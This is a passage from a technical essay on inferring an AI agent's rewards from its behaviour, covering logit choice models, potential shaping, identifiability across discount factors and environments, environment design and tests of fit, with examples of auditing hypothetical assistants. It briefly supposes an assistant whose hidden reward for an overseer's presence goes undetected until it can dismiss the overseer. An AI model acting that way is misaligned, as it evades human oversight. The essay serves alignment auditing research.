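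Lotteries also work only if the agent believes the stated probabilities and weights outcomes by them. If the outcomes are amounts of something, such as minutes, the observer must also allow for risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve language models they tested on choices between investment portfolios. They also point to a problem that Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester described in 2018, which is that a more risk-averse agent may not choose the safer option more often. Suppose the utility of saving x minutes is (1 − exp(−rx))/r, where r measures risk aversion, and the agent chooses between one minute saved for certain and an even chance of three minutes or none. The certain minute's advantage in utility first rises with r and then shrinks towards zero. At τ = 0.1, an agent with r = 1 and a much more cautious one with r = 2.8 both take the certain minute 83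 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by using a utility that is linear in the risk-aversion parameter, so the difference in utility between the options changes steadily with it.

An observer often knows a language model's sampling temperature, but this reveals only κ times each difference in utility, where κ is an unknown constant. Even for one-token answers, the model's scores are its utilities multiplied by κ. If one model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, its utilities may be twice as far apart, or its training may have given it a larger κ. Buchanan and Foster assume that κ is the same for every prompt, which would allow comparisons within one model. But they find that the order of the options can change the measured strength of a preference, so this assumption needs checking for each set of prompts.

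A high sampling temperature does not guarantee noisy choices either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, when asked 300 times to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, gave only two different answers. Its answers were highly concentrated at sampling temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. When asked to write out a whole probability distribution, the same model spread it over 35 destinations in a single call. An observer cannot tell from the sampling temperature which of these two measurements reflects the model's utilities.

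Many studies remove sampling noise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) elicited the utilities of seven models at temperature zero, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) did the same with five wordings of each question. The remaining variation in the answers has to come mainly from other sources, such as the wording. If a model picks an option under four of the five wordings, the log-odds are 1.39, but the noise in this figure is the model's sensitivity to phrasing. A study with different wordings could find a different strength of preference in the same model.

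### Beliefs and values

An agent's choices depend on what it expects as well as on what it wants. Suppose a shortcut may break a rule but saves 4 minutes, which two assistants each value at 2. One assistant has a weight of −2 on violations and is sure the shortcut breaks the rule. The other has a weight of −4 and thinks there is a one-half chance that it does. The expected penalty is 2 for both, so both are indifferent, and repeating the query will not distinguish them.

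The observer can tell both assistants that the shortcut is certain to break the rule. If they believe it, the first still takes the shortcut half the time, while the second takes it only 12 per cent of the time. But the second may halve every probability it is told, treating 100 per cent as 50. It then behaves exactly like the first, whatever probability the observer states.

Bets can measure the belief separately. The shortcut is taken whichever bet the assistant chooses, and the assistant can either save 10 minutes only if the shortcut breaks a rule or save m minutes for certain. If it is indifferent at m = 5, it apparently believes the shortcut has a one-half chance of breaking a rule. This estimate does not depend on how much weight the assistant gives to violations, but it does assume that a saved minute is worth the same whether or not a rule has been broken. If that is false, belief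 and value are confounded again.

Misjudging an agent's beliefs can even reverse the inferred goal. In an example from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have concluded from the odds that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. These goals are opposites in this hand, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action. Observing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish them, as would examining her decision procedure.

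### Why behaviour cannot separate rewards from planning

Planning errors create a similar ambiguity. Suppose a shortcut saves 4 minutes now but leads to breaking a rule two steps later. An assistant that looks ahead but does not care about rules takes it 88 per cent of the time, and so does one that cares about rules but considers only the next step. The observer can distinguish them by offering plans that break the rule immediately. This works because the observer considers only these two candidates and assumes that both pursue what they value.

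Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can still infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. They assume the observer already knows this policy completely.

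Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy, so the planner and reward together fit the data. The proof is trivial, but watching the agent in more environments may not resolve this ambiguity, unlike the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

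A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They consider three contrived explanations:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else;
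- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

All three pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. Running that simplest pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. The true pair could be just as short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture and support it with psychological evidence and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

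The problem of opposite goals does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek low rewards leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program. In the running example, this gives weights of (−0.5, 2) and a temperature of −1. Such an assistant likes breaking rules, dislikes saving time and tends to choose what it likes least. It has the same choice probabilities as the true assistant, and its exchange rate is still 4 minutes per violation.

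Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that measures that also count running time still admit the contrived pairs, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs listed above, but they expect others to take their place. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could make the true pair very short, but choosing that language would require knowing the true pair.

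An observer who only wants to predict the agent's choices under unchanged conditions can use any pair that fits, since they all give the same predictions. The choice of pair matters when the observer wants to know what the agent would do with fewer planning errors, or which of its own actions it would count as mistakes.

### Restricting the planner and looking beyond choices

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. The logit rule with a positive temperature is one such assumption. It excludes the assistant that chooses what it likes least, and leaves only the scale undetermined.

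*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews less restrictive models of planning, in which agents discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to, or are sensitive to risk. It cites experiments in which a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, and reported considerable practical difficulties when they learned the planner and the reward in separate steps. Each added bias makes the model more realistic but gives the observer another quantity to separate from the weights.

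The other reply is to use evidence besides choices. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose. Anyone who could read her program could tell whether she wants to win or lose. An observer can sometimes inspect a trained model's parameters or training process, which no one can do with a person. But the model's internal quantities are unlabelled, so the observer must infer which of them represents, say, the chance of breaking a rule, and the method fails if that inference is wrong.

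### What a wrong choice rule does to the estimate

Since every choice rule is an approximation, the observer needs to know which errors in it are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for an observer who has unlimited data but assumes a different rule from the one the agent follows. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

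The logit rule does fairly well by the weaker standard. It meets that standard exactly when the agent gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely, whatever the exact probabilities. Suppose an agent values three plans at 0, 1 and 3, but picks the best one 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the logit rule correctly infers which plan is best. But the observer also infers that the other two are equally good, both 2.08 units below the best, and so never learns that the agent prefers the middle plan to the worst.

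By the stronger standard, the logit rule and the maximum-entropy model described earlier tolerate only a wrong temperature. The assumption that the agent never errs tolerates no misspecification, even by the weaker standard. An observer who is unsure how consistent the agent is should therefore assume some noise.

Assuming the wrong temperature leaves the ratios of the inferred weights intact only if the agent has the same temperature in every choice. Bliemer and colleagues cite a 1994 survey in which Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly fitted a separate scale to each query, and the query with a dominant option had a much larger scale, meaning less noise, than the others. Suppose the assistant's temperature is 0.5 in query Q, where the faster plan adds no violations, and 1 in a query that offers 7 minutes for one violation. The log-odds are then 2 and 1.5. An observer who assumes a temperature of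 1 in both queries infers weights of 1 per minute saved and −5.5 per violation, which gives an exchange rate of 5.5 minutes per violation instead of the true 4.

For agents that act over many steps, the observer also has to assume a discount factor γ, which sets how much less the agent values later rewards, and a model of how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that arbitrarily small errors in either can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is because data cannot rule out potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This term does not change behaviour at the assumed γ. But if the observer assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, the term leaves an unwanted extra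 reward of 10 for entering a state with Φ = 1,000.

They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause nearly the largest possible error in the inferred reward, both for the logit rule and for any other rule under which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. In the running example, weights of (0.001, −0.004) and (−0.001, 0.004) both make the assistant choose almost at random, picking the faster plan in query Q 50.05 and 49.95 per cent of the time respectively. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred objective.

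These are worst cases. An observer who knows that the assistant picks the faster plan in Q about 73 per cent of the time will not make that particular reversal, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the rewards under consideration might remove some of the other bad cases. But the agent's actual reward has to fall within that limit, and an observer cannot establish this from the choices alone.

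## Inferring the rewards of an agent that plans ahead

In a one-shot query, the agent's choice has no later consequences. When an agent plans ahead, its choice reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards it expects later. The observer sees only their combined effect, which creates ambiguities that one-shot queries do not have.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. The agent is in one of n states. In state s it takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35 per cent as much as one now.

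The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The agent applies the logit rule to these long-run values, so it takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), where V(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

These probabilities, for every state and action, make up the agent's policy. As in the maximum-entropy model from the section on fitting, V(s) accounts for the agent's future randomness. If every state keeps coming up, an observer who watches for long enough can learn the policy from how often the agent takes each action in each state, and can learn the transition probabilities in the same way. The examples below assume that the observer knows both exactly, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

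### Many rewards for one policy

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and substituting for Q(s, a) gives

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except the values V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the policy does not restrict these values. The observer can assign any number v(s) to each state, substitute these numbers for V, and get a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

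To see why, we can add the discounted future value γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′) back to this reward, which gives τ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by τ, exponentiating and summing over actions then gives exp(v(s)/τ), because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines V, and no other function does. If V were another solution and m were the largest value of V − v, then discounted future values under V would exceed those under v by at most γm. V(s) could then exceed v(s) by at most γm in any state, so m ≤ γm. Since γ < 1, m is not positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of V − v is not negative, so V = v.

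Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, but the policy has only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves n degrees of freedom. One of them is harmless because raising every v(s) by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward.

Suppose an assistant works in a system whose activity log is either off (state 1) or on (state 2). At each step, the assistant can leave the log as it is or switch it. The discount factor is 0.9, τ is 1, and the observer sees the assistant choose both actions equally often in both states. With v = (0, 0), the formula gives a reward of ln 0.5 = −0.69 for each action in each state. With v = (10, 0), the reward for switching the log on is −0.69 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 9.31, and the other three rewards are calculated the same way.

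| State and action | Indifferent assistant, v = (0, 0) | Logging assistant, v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Log off, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Log off, switch it on | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Log on, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log on, switch it off | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The indifferent assistant acts at random because its actions make no difference. The logging assistant also acts at random, even though it gains a lot by switching the log on and loses a lot by switching it off. When the log is off, switching it on and then off again is worth a total of 9.31 − 0.9 × 9.69, or about 0.6. Leaving it off for two steps is worth 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.31, which is also about 0.6.

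An observer who must report a single reward might set every v(s) to zero, so that the reward is τ ln π(a|s). Cao and colleagues argue that many methods make this choice implicitly, and so treat the agent as though it were short-sighted. Here, the observer would mistake the logging assistant for the indifferent one.

### Potential shaping

Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)w(s′), where w is the difference between their value functions. If Φ = −w, this is the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over the next state s′, which is the potential shaping term from the previous section. In the example, Φ is −10 when the log is off and 0 when it is on.

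Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, because the terms cancel along any path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that, for an agent that follows the logit rule in a fixed environment, no other change to r(s, a) leaves the policy unchanged.

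This converse relies on the agent's noise. An agent that never errs reveals only which action is best in each state, so many more rewards fit its choices. For instance, the observer could give the best action any positive reward and every other action zero.

Skalse and Abate's work on partial identifiability characterises the ambiguity for three models of behaviour: optimal agents, agents that follow the policy formula above, and "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which value each action on the assumption that all later actions will be optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines the action values in each state up to a constant for that state. This again leaves n free numbers, and changing them is equivalent to potential shaping, as before.

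Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, and find ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 2 for one and 0 for the other have the same average as a reward of 1 for each. The agent behaves identically under both reward functions, but would not if the probabilities changed.

### Varying the discount factor

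The two assistants can behave differently when their situation changes. The table gives the chance that each assistant switches the log on when it is off. In every row, the assistant has the same chance of leaving the log on when it is already on.

| Situation | Indifferent assistant | Logging assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 50% | 98% |
| Discount factor 0.9, switching works half of the time | 50% | 69% |
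| Discount factor 0.9, last step of a job of fixed length | 50% | 99.99% |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the later penalty for switching the log off counts for less. Switching it on and off again is now worth about 4.5 to the logging assistant, compared with 0.5 for staying put.

An observer who sees the assistant's choices at both discount factors can also calculate the reward. Let D be how much more the assistant values the state with the log off than the state with it on when the discount factor is 0.9, and let D′ be the same difference at 0.5. At 0.9, the assistant chooses either action with equal probability, so the reward for switching the log on must be 0.9D higher than for leaving it off, and the reward for leaving it off must be 0.1D higher than for leaving it on. At 0.5, the log-odds of switching it on are 4, so the first difference in reward must also equal 4 + 0.5D′. The log-probabilities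 of staying in the two states differ by 4, so the second difference in reward must equal 0.5D′ − 4. Subtracting 0.1D = 0.5D′ − 4 from 0.9D = 4 + 0.5D′ gives 0.8D = 8, so D = 10, which determines all four rewards up to a shared constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this calculation into a rank test like the one for one-shot queries. For each action a, let Tₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities in one setting and T′ₐ the matrix in the other. The observer places I − γTₐ next to I − γ′T′ₐ, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks these blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In the example its rows are

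- (0.1, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.5) for staying;
- (1, −0.9, 1, −0.5) and (−0.9, 1, −0.5, 1) for switching.

The two rows for staying have the same sum as the two rows for switching. This is the only linear dependence among the four rows, so the rank is 3, as required.

If only the discount factor changes, the condition is simpler. The observer subtracts every other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences, and the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1. Here the difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1.

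Cao and colleagues tried this in a simulated environment with 10 states, 5 actions and random rewards. They gave a fitting program the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting guesses. Every run reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none recovered the true reward. When they also gave the program the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the runs consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

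The two discount factors need to be well apart. If the observer's figure for the difference between the log-probabilities of staying is off by 0.1, the estimate of D changes by 0.125 when the second discount factor is 0.5, and by 8.9 when it is 0.89. The larger error could hide the difference between the two assistants. Cao and colleagues note that the observer can detect this problem in advance from the singular values of the equations, as with one-shot queries.

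An observer cannot set a trained agent's discount factor directly, but can change how long the agent expects a job to last. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects a 44 per cent chance of the job ending after each step, with nothing to gain afterwards, it plans as if its discount factor were about 0.5. This works only if the agent believes what the observer tells it about the job's length, and the observer still has to know the original discount factor.

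A fixed deadline can also reveal the reward. Nothing follows the last step, so the agent's choice there depends only on immediate rewards. The logging assistant acts at random until the last step, when it almost always switches the log on. An observer who never saw a job end would miss this change. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and co-workers, give conditions under which a policy observed until a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what the final state is worth to the agent. When actions have predictable effects, it is then enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, that it can reach every state within d steps, and that the job lasts at least d + 1 steps.

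### Fitting from a limited number of runs

With finite data, the observer estimates the policy and the reward together. As the section on fitting described, this problem is concave when the reward is a weighted sum of features. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that random transitions add a term to the log-likelihood of a finite sample. This term is the gap between the value of the state the agent reached and the value it expected. It averages to zero over infinitely many runs, but in a finite sample it can make the log-likelihood non-concave. The min-max method, which looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is as close to optimal as possible, omits the term and remains convex.

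They also prove that, for this method, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of runs, much as the variance does for one-shot queries. The bound measures errors by the curvature of the fitted function. That curvature is zero along potential shaping, so the bound does not count errors in those directions, and more runs do not reduce them.

### Changing what actions do

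A second environment can replace a second discount factor. If switching works only half the time, the logging assistant switches the log on 69 per cent of the time. The rank test confirms that the observer can recover the assistant's reward from this policy and the original one together.

This relies on the reward depending on the attempt and not on the outcome. If the assistant receives 9.31 only when the log comes on, and 0.31 whenever it stays off, an attempt is worth 4.81 on average. Putting v = (10, 0) into the formula shows that the assistant still acts at random. The potential shaping now depends on the assistant's actual moves, so it cancels in every environment with the same discount factor, and an observer learns nothing by changing the transitions. Rolland and colleagues' test assumes that r(s, a) is the same in both environments. An observer who is unsure what the reward depends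 on should also vary the discount factor or the deadline.

Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many environments the observer tries, the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Their examples include weather and stock prices; for an assistant, the variable could be whether a human overseer is present. As with one-shot queries, a reward that depends only on the overseer's presence adds the same expected amount to every plan, so the observer cannot infer it from the assistant's choices. Planning makes a difference if the assistant can influence the overseer's presence, for example by sending a message that brings them back, because the variable is then no longer exogenous.

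The rank test is also sensitive to errors when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Small errors can make a matrix that fails the test appear to pass, so Rolland and colleagues provide a separate condition for this case.

### Restricting the form of the reward

A single policy can be enough if the observer knows something about the form of the reward. One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, both states lead to the same two next states, so the difference in their values equals the difference in their rewards. If the reward is 1 when the log is on and 0 when it is off, the log-odds of choosing to have it on are 0.9 in either state, and the assistant makes that choice 71 per cent of the time. The observer can reverse this calculation to recover the difference of 1 between the rewards.

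Cao and colleagues show that the general condition is that the transition matrices for different actions differ enough that, if every action gives the same expected next value from each state, all states must have the same value. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying a general reward from two discount factors in one environment. When actions have deterministic effects, the observer can check the condition with a graph that links two states if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states.

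The condition fails for an assistant that alternates between planning and acting whatever it chooses. Adding 1 to the reward of every planning state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every acting state does not change any of its decisions. The assistant cannot influence which phase it is in, so the phase is another exogenous variable.

An observer who assumes a state-only reward can partly check that assumption, because such a reward does not fit every policy. In the example, a state-only reward requires the log-odds of choosing to have the log on to be the same in both states. The logging assistant passes this check at both discount factors, even though its reward also depends on its actions. At 0.9 the fitted state-only reward is constant, and at 0.5 it makes logging worth 8 more than not logging. An observer who saw only one of the two policies would have no sign that the assumption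 was wrong.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features also reduces the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant values having the log on and incurs a fixed penalty for each switch. The value of the next state raises the log-odds of switching in one state and lowers them equally in the other, so the average of the two log-odds is minus the penalty. The observer can then calculate the value of having the log on, so one policy is enough to identify both weights. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to such rewards when the observer has two policies, and note that fewer features make identification easier. The logging assistant's reward does not have this form either, and an observer who assumed it did would again conclude from its random behaviour that it is indifferent.

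### Which conclusions survive the ambiguity

If the observer knows the reward only up to potential shaping, any of the equivalent rewards correctly predicts what the agent will do in the same environment. The equivalent rewards also give the same difference in value between any two policies from a given starting state, because shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to both values.

The observer can also predict how the agent will respond to a new incentive of known size. Suppose a developer adds a penalty of 2 for switching the log off. Under either reward in the example, the assistant would then switch the log off 24 per cent of the time when it is on. It would switch the log on only 30 per cent of the time when it is off, because switching it off again later would incur the penalty.

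By contrast, the observer cannot infer what the agent gains from a single action or which state it would rather start in. The logging assistant values starting with the log off 10 units more than starting with it on, whereas the indifferent assistant values both equally. The observer also cannot predict behaviour under a different discount factor or, in general, after the effects of actions change.

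Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which observing an agent in several environments makes it safe to use the inferred reward in a new one, even if the observations don't identify the true reward. By Cao and colleagues' formula, any remaining difference between the candidate rewards must be potential shaping in the new environment. The reward for being watched can violate this condition. The observer can ignore that reward as long as the assistant has no influence over the overseer. But if a later version of the system lets the assistant dismiss the overseer, the same reward could determine what the assistant does, and none of the earlier observations would have revealed it.

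### Choosing environments

Some environments reveal more about an agent's rewards than others, so the observer can treat the choice of environment as the query. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this for agents that never err and whose rewards depend only on the state. Such agents' choices contain no noise against which to measure the scale of the reward, so at best the observer learns the reward up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

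They first let the observer choose any transition probabilities. To find the state the agent likes best, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The observer can test all the pairs in one environment, which halves the number of candidates, and finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a lottery that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds of each lottery by repeated halving to locate that state's reward between the two extremes. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of one hundredth of the range, about 20 are enough, provided the observer sees what the agent does in every state.

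Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a method that can only place walls in a maze. After each observation, the method compares ten random mazes and picks the one that would rule out the most remaining candidate rewards if the agent responded in the least informative way. In a 10 × 10 maze, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried.

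*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to observe an agent, which may be noisy. For each candidate environment, the method finds the policy that does best on average over the rewards that still seem plausible, and calculates how much reward this policy is expected to lose compared with one designed for the true reward. It then observes the agent in the environment where this expected loss is largest. If the largest loss is zero, the average of the plausible rewards gives an optimal policy in every candidate environment. The method therefore doesn't use observations to distinguish between rewards that lead to the same decisions. But it calculates the loss only for the candidate environments, so an auditor has to include the situations that cause concern, even if they are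 unlikely.

In a maze environment with three goals and several strips of lava, the method located all three goals and most of the lava after two runs in each of three mazes. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal, and using random mazes didn't reveal all three either. Some of the random mazes had no route to any goal, so the agent's behaviour in them carried no information.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested an approximate version on larger tasks, including simulated robots. Each method learned a reward from 50 runs, then used that reward to train a new policy in environments where the method had not observed the expert. The table shows average performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

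| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Designing the environments helped in the maze and the Swimmer task. In the other two tasks, random environments did slightly better, though by less than the margin of error. Using several environments clearly improved results on three of the four tasks, even when the environments were random. In the Swimmer task, directly copying the expert scored 130, higher than any method that inferred a reward, so a learned reward is not always the best way to transfer behaviour.

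Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024), in *AMBER*, generate environments by an information-theoretic criterion instead, and report that this also improves reward learning.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) applies expected information gain to whole runs. The method samples rewards from the current posterior, simulates runs under each one, and measures how much more probable a run is under the reward that produced it than on average over the sampled rewards. It could in principle choose transition probabilities, but the experiments varied only the starting state.

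They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with unknown penalties for water, mud and lava, and on a 7 × 7 grid with random rewards. In both, it reduced uncertainty faster than random starting states and than two rules based on other kinds of entropy. One of those rules starts the agent where its actions are hardest to predict. The smaller grid contained a "jail" square with no exit, where every action has the same result and the agent therefore acts at random. The rule started the agent in the jail every time, so its actions gave no information about the rewards. Like uncertainty sampling with one-shot queries, the rule doesn't distinguish between actions that are hard to predict because the agent is indifferent and actions that are hard to predict because the observer doesn't know the rewards.

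The observer learned more from a whole run than from a single action, but less than from the same number of single actions in separately chosen states. Long runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when setting up a new state takes more effort than letting the agent continue.

All these designs assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) instead fix the rewards and choose environments that reveal how many steps ahead an agent looks and how much it remembers. Their simulated agents pay to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then pick a path through it.

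In a tree two levels deep, agents that looked one, two or three steps ahead behaved identically, so the observer could only guess between them and was right a third of the time. In a tree six levels deep, the observer was right 72 per cent of the time. When the observer also had to infer memory, a five-level tree, the deepest in that test, gave the most information overall, but trees of three or four levels gave more information per reward the agent uncovered. Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to rank the trees without repeating the full calculation. The network picked the right tree, but always choosing the largest tree gave the same result, so this small set of trees is a weak test of the network.

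An observer who knows neither the rewards nor the planning depth cannot run the two kinds of design one after the other, because each must start from the other's result. For example, the logging assistant acts at random when it looks far ahead at a discount factor of 0.9, but a short-sighted assistant that did not care about the log would also act at random.

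## Testing whether one utility function describes the agent

Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the weights, assuming that some set of weights in the choice model describes the agent. It does not test that assumption. Under the logit rule, an answer carries the most information when both options are equally likely, so for any given list of queries, an agent that flips a coin every time produces the smallest standard errors. After 100 answers each to P and Q, its standard errors would be 0.10 and 0.45, compared with 0.11 and 0.49 for the assistant in the running example.

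Suppose a second assistant has two modes. In a random half of its choices its weights are (0.5, 0), so it ignores rules, and in the other half they are (0.5, −4). The table compares it with an assistant that always has weights (0.5, −2).

| Query | Picks the first plan, one set of weights | Picks the first plan, two modes |
|---|---|---|
| P: 4 minutes for one violation | 50% | 50% |
| Q: 2 minutes, no violation | 73% | 73% |
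| 4 minutes for two violations | 12% | 44% |
| 10 minutes for one violation | 95% | 86% |
| No minutes for three violations | 0.25% | 25% |

An observer who asks only P and Q will fit weights close to (0.5, −2) to either assistant, and more answers will shrink the margins of error towards zero. The fitted model then predicts that the two-mode assistant breaks three rules for no benefit about once in 400 choices, when it actually does so once in four. The efficient design from earlier, which offers 7 minutes or 1 minute for a violation, has the same problem. A single utility function also fits the two-mode assistant's choice rates on those questions exactly, but with weights of (0.24, −0.97), about half the size.

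Both fits are exact because two weights can reproduce any two choice probabilities. To detect a misfit, the observer needs more distinct queries than weights. Suppose the observer adds 100 answers to the third query in the table, and the assistant picks the first plan 50, 73 and 44 times in the three queries. The best logit fit has weights (0.29, −0.79) and gives expected counts of 59, 64 and 40. Pearson's statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/(np(1 − p)) over the queries, where n is the number of answers to each query and p is the fitted probability of picking the first plan. Here it is 7.7. With three queries and two weights there is one degree of freedom, so the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84 and the observer rejects the model.

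### A shrinking posterior

Bayesian audits have the same limitation. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward function from pairs of responses, one from a language model trained to avoid toxic text and one from the original model. They treat the trained model's response as the preferred one and fit a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry model in five rounds. After each round they calculate the log determinant of the posterior covariance, which measures the volume of weights that remain plausible. It fell every time, which they take as evidence that the reward was becoming less ambiguous.

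But the determinant falls with almost any data. Each answer adds roughly p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the inverse covariance, and contradictory answers add the most because they push p towards one half. The determinant would fall even if every query were P, which cannot separate the two weights. Bou and colleagues' approximation also treats the weights as independent, which can understate their uncertainty. In the earlier example with 200 answers to P and a prior, the posterior standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.97, but the best such approximation gives 0.035 and 0.14.

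On a second data set, about helpfulness, the posterior for an 8-billion-parameter model narrowed in the same way, although the fitted reward correctly predicted only 73 per cent of the comparisons. Bou and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the reward was strongly correlated with how unusual a text was. The uncertainty is therefore useful as a warning, but the correlation mostly follows from the linear model, in which uncertainty grows with the size of the attributes.

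Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They knew the true reward, a toxicity classifier, and trained the original model on the inferred rewards instead. Training on the rewards from rounds 2 to 5 reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier. With the reward from round 1, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. An auditor who doesn't know the true reward can also retrain a model on an inferred one, but can't compare the result with training on the true reward.

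### Predicting choices outside the fit

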